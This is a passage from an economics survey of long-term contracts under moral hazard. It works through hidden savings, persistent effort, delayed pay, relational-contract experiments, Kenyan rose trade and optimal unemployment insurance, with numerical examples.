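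Williams treats marginal utility as a second variable, as Werning does. With exponential utility, however, marginal utility is proportional to utility, so W again determines pay. He derives a contract from the agent's first-order conditions and then proves that the agent would follow it. If the principal can see savings, hidden effort mainly reduces how hard the agent works and slightly distorts when he consumes. If she can't, the timing of his consumption is no longer distorted, but he works even less. In either case, she can implement the contract with a constant payment and a constant share of output, plus a constant tax on the agent's savings if she can see them.

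### Savings without commitment

Savings also matter in relational contracts because they make it easier for the agent to leave. *Relational Contracts: Public versus Private Savings* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2023) studies a principal who can see effort but can't commit to paying for it. Nothing depends on luck, so savings don't protect the agent against bad results. But he can work for a while, secretly spending less than agreed, and then stop working and live on his savings.

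Suppose the agent's utility from consumption is logarithmic, effort e produces e and costs him e²/2, and he could live on his initial savings at 0.61 a period. The best arrangement has him work at e = 1 and consume 1 every period. If the principal can see his savings, she can pay a constant 0.39, and he covers the rest from his savings. If she can't, a constant wage would tempt him to save up and quit, so she has to hold back some of his pay until later. At a discount factor of 0.6, she pays 0.34 in the first period, 0.39 in the second and 0.43 in the third, and pay then rises towards 0.50.

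Pay rises because the agent gets richer as he works, so each further payment is worth less to him. But the principal keeps a promise only if her future profit is worth at least as much as the payment. In this example, she can sustain the best arrangement with visible savings if the discount factor is at least 0.39, but with hidden savings it must be at least 0.50.

If the parties are too impatient for the best arrangement, the relationship develops in opposite ways depending on whether the principal can see the agent's savings. With hidden savings, effort may be constant at first but eventually falls. The agent becomes more expensive to motivate, which reduces the principal's future profit and therefore the pay she can credibly promise. She has to ask for less effort, which reduces her profit further. Pay falls too, while the agent's savings grow. With visible savings, the agreement also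 specifies how much he must consume, and saving too much ends the relationship just as shirking does. He consumes a lot at first and uses up his savings. As he gets poorer, he becomes cheaper to motivate, so pay and effort rise and the relationship approaches full efficiency.

Like the households in Thomas and Worrall's model, this agent gets poorer, but for a different reason. The households' poverty made it cheaper to induce honest reports, while the agent's poverty makes the principal's promises more credible. Dilmé and Garrett connect this to an argument by the legal scholars Todd Henderson and James Spindler that social norms that discourage saving make employees dependent on their jobs and therefore easier to motivate.

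### When effort has lasting effects

Past effort can also be a kind of hidden wealth. A salesman who spent the year building contacts will find it easier to succeed next year than one who was merely lucky, even though their records look the same.

In such cases the principal can't just check that the agent wouldn't gain from a single shirk, because he might gain from shirking repeatedly. Suppose a risk-neutral agent works for two periods. In the first period his chance of success is 0.9 if he works and 0.6 if he doesn't, as usual. In the second it is 0.9 only if he has worked in both periods, and otherwise 0.6. A bonus of 3.33 motivates him in the second period if he worked in the first. If he shirks in the first period and works in the second, he saves 1 in effort but loses 0.90 of the later bonus in expected discounted terms, so a first-period bonus of only 0.33 would deter this. But once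 he has shirked, working in the second period doesn't raise his chance of success, so he shirks again. With that first-period bonus, he saves 1.90 in effort and loses 1.00 in expected bonuses, both discounted. To prevent this, the first bonus must also be 3.33.

A recursive solution therefore has to keep track of the agent who shirked as well as the one who worked. Ana Fernandes and Christopher Phelan developed one in 2000 for effort that affects results in the same period and the next. The principal records W and the previous effort, along with what the same terms would be worth to an agent who had deviated. Their model has only two levels of effort and two possible results, and the problem grows quickly if either number increases.

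Jarque (2008), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence*, found a class of problems in which none of this is necessary. Results depend on a stock of past effort, s, which shrinks to a fraction ρ of its size each period unless the agent adds to it, and the cost of effort is linear. Effort in a period is therefore s minus ρ times the previous stock. Adding up the agent's costs over time gives

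total cost = Σ δᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − δρ) × sₜ,

where sₜ is the stock in period t. The agent in effect chooses a new stock every period at a cost of 1 − δρ per unit, and his earlier choices drop out of the calculation. This is an ordinary problem without lasting effects, and W is enough to solve it.

Suppose ρ is 0.4 and the chance of success rises in proportion to the stock, from 0.6 at zero to 0.9 at one. To keep the stock at one, the agent puts in 1 unit of effort in the first period and 0.6 in each later period. Each unit of stock takes a net 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 units of effort, so the gap between his payoffs after success and failure can fall from 3.33 to 2.13. Pay follows the same path as for a worker who needs 0.64 units of effort each period for the same chance of success and whose effort has no lasting effect, so someone who sees only pay and results can't tell the two cases apart.

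Linear costs solve the problem here, although they cause trouble when the agent can save. An agent with linear costs doesn't care when he makes an effort, so he can make up for earlier shirking at a known cost, and his past effort doesn't affect what he wants to do next. The method works only if the principal never wants the stock to fall faster than it shrinks by itself, since effort can't be negative. Jarque expects contracts to look quite different if the cost of effort rises more than proportionally with effort.

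Optimal contracts can also differ from those in the standard model if past effort matters as much as current effort. Toshihiko Mukoyama and Ayşegül Şahin in 2005, and Illoong Kwon in 2006, found that when effort has very persistent effects, the principal may do best to insure the agent fully in the first periods and base incentives on later results. In Jarque's class of problems, where older effort always counts for less, full insurance is never optimal.

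## What do field data and experiments show?

This theory is hard to test because payroll records don't contain effort or promised utility, and rival explanations often predict the same wages. Jarque's two kinds of worker, for example, receive the same pay although effort has lasting effects for only one of them. Researchers have therefore looked for jobs or places where the theory predicts different contracts, built small markets in the laboratory, and compared how well competing models fit what households earn and spend.

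### Delayed pay and wage premiums

If delayed pay serves as a bond, as Lazear argued, firms don't need it where workers are easy to monitor, so it should be rarer in those jobs. Hutchens (1987), in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts*, treated repetitive jobs as easy to monitor. He combined a US survey that follows workers over time with an official dictionary of the tasks in each occupation. Repetitive jobs tended to lack pensions and mandatory retirement, and workers stayed in them for less time.

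Training could explain the same pattern. Repetitive jobs usually take little time to learn, so firms lose less when a worker leaves and have less reason to offer a pension to keep him. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, note that several studies of pay within single firms find pay rising with seniority by more than productivity gains can explain, but that the data usually can't separate the effects of incentives from those of skills.

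Delayed pay should also affect whom firms hire. In *Delayed Payment Contracts and a Firm's Propensity to Hire Older Workers* (1986), Hutchens notes that some firms employ many older workers but rarely hire workers at that age. He argues that delayed pay works like a fixed cost of employing someone, which a firm would rather spread over a long career. Training costs have the same effect, so this pattern isn't conclusive evidence of delayed pay either.

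Lazear's contract needs a fixed leaving date, but the United States has banned most mandatory retirement. David Balan, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the ban and other developments led firms to make fewer of these contracts with young workers, or none. He looks for evidence of this in a long-running survey of US households.

Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin tested the threat of dismissal more directly in a 1991 paper. They compared the plants of a large US manufacturer that paid similar wages everywhere, while wages at other employers varied widely from town to town, so its workers earned a large premium in some towns and a small one in others. Plants with larger premiums dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. Dismissals were also rarer where the local labour market made losing a job more costly, as Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory predicts.

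In Shapiro and Stiglitz's basic model, nobody shirks once the wage is high enough, so a larger premium wouldn't reduce dismissals. The finding that it does makes sense if some workers dislike effort more than others. In the running example, a job worth 3.70 more than the alternative deters shirking by anyone whose effort costs him at most 1. If the job is worth only 2.70 more, it deters only those with a cost of up to 0.73. But a plant that pays well by local standards also attracts better applicants, and its workers may behave well because they feel well treated. Both would reduce disciplinary dismissals even if workers didn't fear losing their jobs.

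Experimenters can remove differences in skill by setting each participant's productivity. In *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*, Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2004) set up three-period jobs. In theory the firm should pay nothing in the first period, when the worker is productive, and a positive wage in the third, when he produces nothing. Workers responded strongly to promised future wages and chose the effort that was best for them in about 70 percent of cases. Firms that were reluctant to postpone pay learned over time that doing so benefited them.

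Some of the effort came from workers returning a favour, which the theory of delayed pay leaves out. Workers increased their effort when a person offered more than the theory requires, but not when a computer made similar offers. In the published version, *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts* (2011), Huck and colleagues compare firms that can commit to later wages, firms that can't, and firms that can't commit but can build a reputation.

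### Why large firms pay executives more

An executive's effort is much harder to judge than a routine worker's. The theory predicts that the firm must therefore tie his pay more closely to results and pay him more to compensate for the risk.

In the running example with square-root utility, this cost can grow quickly. When shirking lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, the principal needs a utility gap of 3.33 between success and failure, and compensating the agent for risk costs her 1.00. If shirking lowers the chance only to 0.7, she needs a gap of 5, so she pays 30.25 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. Her average payment is then 27.25, of which 2.25 compensates the agent for risk.

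Gayle, Golan and Miller (2015), in *Promotion, Turnover, and Compensation in the Executive Labor Market*, estimated what accounts for the difference in executives' pay between large and small firms. An earlier version, *Promotion, Turnover and Compensation in the Executive Market* (2009), describes the data, which match executives to their publicly listed firms over many years. From these records they construct a career hierarchy, then estimate a model in which executives acquire skills, change firms and need incentives.

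One study finds that signals of effort are weaker in larger firms and for executives of higher rank. The extra pay that compensates executives for the resulting risk accounts for about 80 percent of the gap in total pay between large and small firms.

Education and experience affect pay in the estimates, but their effects on the pay gap between large and small firms cancel out. Large firms hiring more educated and experienced people therefore doesn't explain the gap. Larger firms are also willing to pay more than smaller ones to attract executives.

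The 80 percent figure depends on the model, because nobody observes how hard executives work. The estimates of the quality of the evidence are based on how pay varies with results and assume that firms write the best possible contracts. If executives at large firms influence their own pay, the model could count part of what they extract as compensation for risk.

### Effort without enforceable contracts

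In MacLeod and Malcomson's theory, a valuable relationship can enforce an agreement without a court. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested whether such relationships form by themselves in a market of strangers.

In their experiment, which lasted 15 periods, seven participants acted as firms and ten as workers, so at least three workers had no job in each period. A firm offered a wage and stated the effort it wanted, but the worker could choose any effort from 1 to 10. If he chose e, the firm earned 10e minus the wage. The worker's cost of effort rose from 0 at e = 1 to 18 at e = 10, and a worker without a job earned 5. Firms could make their offers public or send them to one worker, identified by a fixed number.

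If everyone cares only about money and knows that everyone else does too, this market should fail. In the last period, a worker chooses an effort of 1 whatever his pay, so cooperation unravels back to the first period, as it does in Fuchs's model with a known end date and no money burning.

In the experiment, effort averaged 6.9. Most firms approached workers privately and punished low effort by not rehiring the worker. In a control version, participants received new numbers every period, so they couldn't recognize one another, and effort averaged 3.3.

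The experiment left open whether the fear of unemployment was essential. The 2008 study therefore reversed the numbers, with ten firms and seven workers, so that a worker who shirked could always find another job. Each of its 15 sessions used a different group of 17 students in Zurich. A student earned about 60 Swiss francs for two hours. The table gives average effort and wages in both markets. The last column covers the case where the experimenters forced workers to deliver the effort they had agreed to.

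| Market | Effort, same partners possible | Effort, no recognition | Wage, same partners possible | Wage, no recognition | Wage, enforced effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, seven firms | 6.9 | 3.3 | 40.1 | 24.3 | 33.3 |
| Seven workers, ten firms | 6.7 | 4.9 | 54.2 | 41.6 | 72.6 |

Effort was almost the same in both markets, so unemployment isn't needed to motivate workers, as MacLeod and Malcomson predicted. When jobs are plentiful, a firm has to make its own job better than the others, and the firms in the experiment did so. Their best public offers stayed at around 40, while their best offers to current workers rose from under 50 in the second period to 60 in the thirteenth. When the experimenters enforced effort, firms offered their current workers no more than they offered the public.

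The firms also made these better offers depend on past effort. A worker whose effort had been below 5 had less than a 10 percent chance of a high-wage offer from the same firm. The chance was about 30 percent after an effort of 5 or 6, and 90 percent after an effort of 10. Raising effort from 5 to 10 cost a worker 12 points. The average gap between private and public wages was 14.6 points, so the better chance of a high-wage offer was worth about 0.6 × 14.6 = 8.8 points in the next period. To recover the full cost, the worker needed another 3.2 points from later periods.

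Brown and colleagues attribute the survival of cooperation to a minority of fair-minded workers, who give the agreed effort if they get a reasonable share of the gains. Selfish workers can then profit by imitating them until near the end. This fits the pattern of average effort, which rose from about 6 to about 8 and then fell to about 5 in the final periods. It also explains why firms didn't compete harder for each other's workers. They expected less effort from workers who had switched, and the median effort was in fact 5 for those who switched and 9 for those who stayed.

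Fairness alone explains a large part of the effort. Where workers were scarce, participants exceeded the minimum effort by 3.9 when they couldn't recognize each other and by 5.7 when they could. Where jobs were scarce, they exceeded it by 2.3 and 5.9. The prospect of future trade raised effort more when workers had fewer alternatives, and higher wages made up the difference when they had more.

Competition for workers shortened the relationships. When jobs were scarce, more than a third of trades took place in relationships of over ten periods, compared with only a tenth when workers were scarce. The difference was only borderline significant because sessions varied a lot. Firms were equally willing to renew in both markets, but workers rejected 28 percent of renewed offers when workers were scarce and 2 percent when jobs were scarce. US workers also quit more often in economic expansions,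 according to field studies that Brown and colleagues cite.

Long relationships were more productive. When workers were scarce, pairs that traded only once earned 39 points together out of a possible 77, while pairs that stayed together for more than ten periods earned 76 per period. Part of this gap may exist because pairs that got on badly separated early.

Wages also responded less to competition when effort depended on relationships. With enforced effort, the average wage was 39.3 higher in the market with scarce workers. With unenforced effort and fixed partners, it was 14.1 higher. MacLeod and Malcomson's theory allows for such rigid wages, because the parties' expectations can determine how they divide the surplus.

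These experiments test the part of the theory about broken promises but not the part about luck. The firm saw the worker's exact effort, so it never had to dismiss an honest worker to keep the threat of dismissal credible.

### What a trading relationship is worth

Kenyan rose growers face both bad luck and broken promises. Roses spoil quickly, so a court can hardly check a foreign buyer's claim that a shipment arrived in bad condition. In a survey of 74 growers, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts included any terms on volume, quality or delivery dates.

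Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, measured the value of direct relationships between growers and buyers. Growers can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices change constantly, while prices in direct relationships stay fixed for most of the year. Each change in the auction price therefore tempts one side to cheat.

Suppose a grower has agreed to sell 10,000 roses a week to a buyer at 20 cents each, and the auction price rises to 30 cents. The grower could make an extra $1,000 by sending that week's roses to the auction. If the grower delivers them to the buyer anyway, it must value the future of the relationship at $1,000 or more. If the auction price falls to 12 cents, the buyer could save $800 by rejecting the roses and buying at the auction, so a buyer who accepts them must value the future of the relationship at $800 or more. Both inferences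 use the enforcement constraint from relational contracts, with the observed gain from breaking the agreement giving a minimum for the unobserved value of continuing it.

The constraint can also limit how much the two sides trade. If the auction price at the peak is 40 cents instead of 30, the grower gains twice as much from cheating on each rose. A relationship worth $1,000 to the grower can then support a weekly order of at most 5,000 roses. Macchiavello and Morjaria found evidence of this limit in customs records of every rose export over four years.

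Macchiavello and Morjaria also found that relationships become more valuable with age. Levin's stationary contract doesn't explain this, because the value of the relationship stays the same over time. The survival of only good relationships doesn't seem to explain it either, because the pattern remains when they control for fixed differences between relationships. They attribute the increase to reputation, since a buyer gradually learns whether a grower is reliable.

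They tested this explanation using the ethnic violence that broke out in some of the growers' regions after a disputed presidential election in December 2007. The 42 growers in these regions reported that, on average, half of their workers were missing, and they could replace only about 5 percent of the missing workers. Growers elsewhere reported 1 percent missing. The affected growers couldn't supply every buyer, so they had to choose which ones to disappoint. Some paid overtime or set up camps for workers who were in danger.

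Growers gave priority to buyers they had known for a moderate time. New buyers received less, because a new relationship isn't yet worth much. The oldest buyers also received less, although their relationships were worth the most, so growers weren't only trying to keep their most valuable relationships. An old buyer has already seen years of reliable deliveries, so one more delivery in a crisis teaches him little, and the grower risks less by letting him down. Macchiavello and Morjaria conclude that neither enforcement nor insurance can explain this pattern without reputation.

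According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, sales returned to their earlier level the next season. The estimate of a relationship's value is only a lower bound, because it shows that the future was worth more than the largest temptation but not how much more. The four years also include only one such crisis.

### Which problem limits insurance?

Full insurance would keep a household's spending steady whatever happened to its own income. Real households have less insurance than that, in theory because they may hide their effort or income, or be free to walk away from an arrangement. They may also have access to nothing better than a savings account.

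Karaivanov and Townsend (2013), in *Dynamic Financial Constraints*, compared six models of the finance available to Thai households that run small farms and businesses: no access to finance, saving only, saving and borrowing, full insurance, the best insurance possible when effort is hidden, and the best insurance possible when people can leave. They solved each model by linear programming, the method that Phelan and Townsend had used for long contracts. The solutions are probabilities, so Karaivanov and Townsend could calculate how likely each model was to produce the data and choose the one with the highest likelihood. They had to estimate the distribution of promised utility across households, because no survey records it.

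The models with only saving or ordinary borrowing fitted best in the countryside, while the model with hidden effort fitted best in the towns. The insurance models did poorly in the countryside mainly because of the data on business investment. Rural households change their business assets very little, and those with few assets earn high returns on them, which suggests that they can't get the money to expand. When Karaivanov and Townsend used only the data on rural income and spending, the hidden effort model fitted well there too, although it sometimes tied with other models. Help from relatives moved rural households closer to full insurance.

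The method can fail when the data are poor. Karaivanov and Townsend generated artificial data from a model with hidden effort and tested whether the method could identify that model. With data on income, assets and investment alone, they could rule out only the model without finance. Adding spending data helped considerably, but larger errors in the data made it harder to tell the models apart.

Cynthia Kinnan reached a different answer for rural Thailand with a test that doesn't need a complete model. As earlier sections explained, when effort is hidden, what the principal owes an agent next period can be worked out from the agent's pay today. A similar property holds for households that are free to leave an insurance arrangement. So if two households spent the same amount last month, it shouldn't matter whether their earlier harvests were good or bad, because last month's spending already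 reflects everything relevant about the past.

Hidden income breaks this link, for the same reason that it can break the inverse Euler equation. Kinnan found that past income still helped predict spending, which is evidence for hidden income and against the other two explanations. Errors in the spending data can produce the same result, because past income then helps correct for them, so the test has to allow for such errors.

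The two findings may be compatible. Karaivanov and Townsend's comparison doesn't include hidden income, but Cole and Kocherlakota showed that if households can hide both income and savings, the best possible insurance is no better than ordinary saving and borrowing in a bond market. A village with hidden income could therefore look like one where people simply have access to credit.

Other researchers have tested the inverse Euler equation against the ordinary one. The average of 1/u′(c) should follow a predictable path if a planner controls saving, while the average of u′(c) should follow one if people save for themselves. Ethan Ligon compared the two equations in 1998 using spending in Indian villages. In 2009, Narayana Kocherlakota and Luigi Pistaferri used the difference between the equations to explain returns on financial assets in the United States, Britain and Italy.

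The two averages can move very differently. Suppose u′(c) = 1/c², and that half of the population consumes 8 and the other half 12. A year later they consume 7 and 13. The average of 1/u′(c), which is the average of c², rises 5 percent, from 104 to 109, because the rich consume more. The average of u′(c) rises 17 percent because the poor consume less. An asset that pays well when inequality increases is therefore worth more if people can only save for themselves, and worth less if society provides the best insurance possible given people's private information.

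According to Karaivanov and Townsend, both studies favoured the model with private information. When they ran Ligon's test on their own Thai data, the results were mixed and depended on the sample and the method. They also cite work by Tobias Broer on US households, in which an ordinary model of saving fitted better than one where people can leave an insurance arrangement. The inverse Euler equation requires that people can't save in secret, which seems more plausible in a village where neighbours see each other's grain stores than in a modern economy with bank accounts.

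### Should unemployment benefits fall over time?

Unemployment insurance is the clearest policy application of the theory. A government wants to insure people who lose their jobs but can't see how hard they look for new ones. In 1997 Hugo Hopenhayn and Juan Pablo Nicolini treated the government as a principal and the unemployed person as an agent whose success is finding a job.

"Optimal Unemployment Insurance" (Hopenhayn and Nicolini, 1997) concludes that benefits should fall the longer a worker is unemployed. It also recommends taxing the worker's wages after they find a job, at a rate that under mild conditions should be higher the longer they were unemployed. Without the tax, the government could punish a long search only by cutting benefits, and it is cheaper to spread the punishment over the rest of the worker's life.

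Suppose searching for a job lowers an unemployed person's utility by 1 and gives him a 0.3 chance of finding one in each period, while not searching gives him no chance. A job pays 25 a period forever, his utility from consumption is the square root of the amount he consumes, and the discount factor is 0.9. As with dismissal in the running example, he searches only if 0.3 × 0.9 × the gain in lifetime utility from having a job rather than staying unemployed is at least 1, so that gain must be at least 3.70.

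The table shows the cheapest policy that achieves this, starting from a promise at which the worker pays no tax if he finds a job in the first period. The last column gives the cheapest benefits if the government can't tax him later.

| Period of unemployment | Benefit | Take-home pay if he finds a job in this period | Benefit without a later tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.30 | 25.00 | 24.30 |
| 2 | 24.01 | 24.70 | 21.43 |
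| 6 | 22.85 | 23.52 | 21.43 |
| 11 | 21.43 | 22.09 | 21.43 |

Each period without a job lowers the worker's promised utility by 0.30. The contract spreads this loss over all later periods, so his benefit and his take-home pay in a future job fall by a little more than 1 percent each time. If he finds a job in the eleventh period, he pays a tax of 2.91 a period from then on.

Without a tax, the value of a job is fixed, so the government can create the gap of 3.70 only by making unemployment worse. It has to cut the benefit immediately to a level that it would not reach until the eleventh period with a tax.

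The benefits and taxes satisfy the inverse Euler equation. The marginal cost of utility is 9.86 in the first period. In the second, it is 10.00 if the worker has found a job (probability 0.3) and 9.80 if he hasn't (probability 0.7), for an average of 9.86.

Hopenhayn and Nicolini calibrated their model to the United States, where unemployment benefits at the time typically replaced part of the former wage for 26 weeks and then stopped. They found that the cheapest contract that would leave an unemployed person as well off as this system did would cost roughly 30 percent less. Under that contract, benefits would start close to the former wage and fall slowly, whereas the existing system gave too little insurance at first and then removed it all at once.

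The calculation assumes that the person has no savings, so he spends exactly what the government gives him, and that a new job lasts forever. Savings change the recommendation considerably. In Mitchell and Zhang's model, described earlier, benefits should rise during unemployment if savings are hidden. Robert Shimer and Iván Werning found in 2008 that a constant benefit and a constant tax are best for people with exponential utility who can save and borrow freely. In both cases consumption still falls during unemployment, because the person uses up his savings.

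In 2018, Jonas Kolsrud, Camille Landais, Peter Nilsson and Johannes Spinnewijn used Swedish data to study the timing of unemployment benefits. For each part of an unemployment spell, they compared what an extra krona of benefits is worth to recipients with what it costs the government, without assuming a particular model of job search or saving.

The value of an extra krona of benefits depends on how far consumption has fallen. If an unemployed person consumes 10 percent less than before and his relative risk aversion is 3, a krona is worth about 30 percent more to him than when he was employed. Providing it costs more than one krona, because higher benefits make people search less and stay unemployed longer. In theory, benefits paid late in the spell should be especially costly, because expecting them reduces the incentive to search from the first day onward, whereas early benefits can't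 discourage search after they stop.

Swedish unemployment benefits replaced 80 percent of former earnings up to a cap, and at times the cap for the first 20 weeks differed from the cap for later weeks. Kolsrud and colleagues could therefore measure how early and late benefits affected the length of unemployment by comparing people with earnings just below and just above each cap. They found that early benefits were, if anything, more costly than late ones. People still unemployed after 20 weeks may respond less to benefits because jobs have become harder for them to find, or because those who respond most have already left unemployment.

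Kolsrud and colleagues also calculated spending from Swedish records of income and wealth. Consumption dropped sharply at the start of unemployment and fell further as it continued, so late benefits were worth more than early ones. They concluded that Sweden's benefits, which stayed level throughout unemployment, were too generous overall, but found no support for reducing them over time.

The Swedish results concern small changes to an existing system, for people with earnings near the cap, while Hopenhayn and Nicolini redesigned the whole contract. Their conclusions differ most on benefits. A falling benefit is the cheapest policy if people have no savings, but in Sweden consumption already fell during unemployment under a flat benefit, as it does when people draw on their own wealth. Kolsrud and colleagues didn't examine a tax that depends on how long someone was unemployed, so their findings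 provide little evidence on that half of Hopenhayn and Nicolini's proposal.
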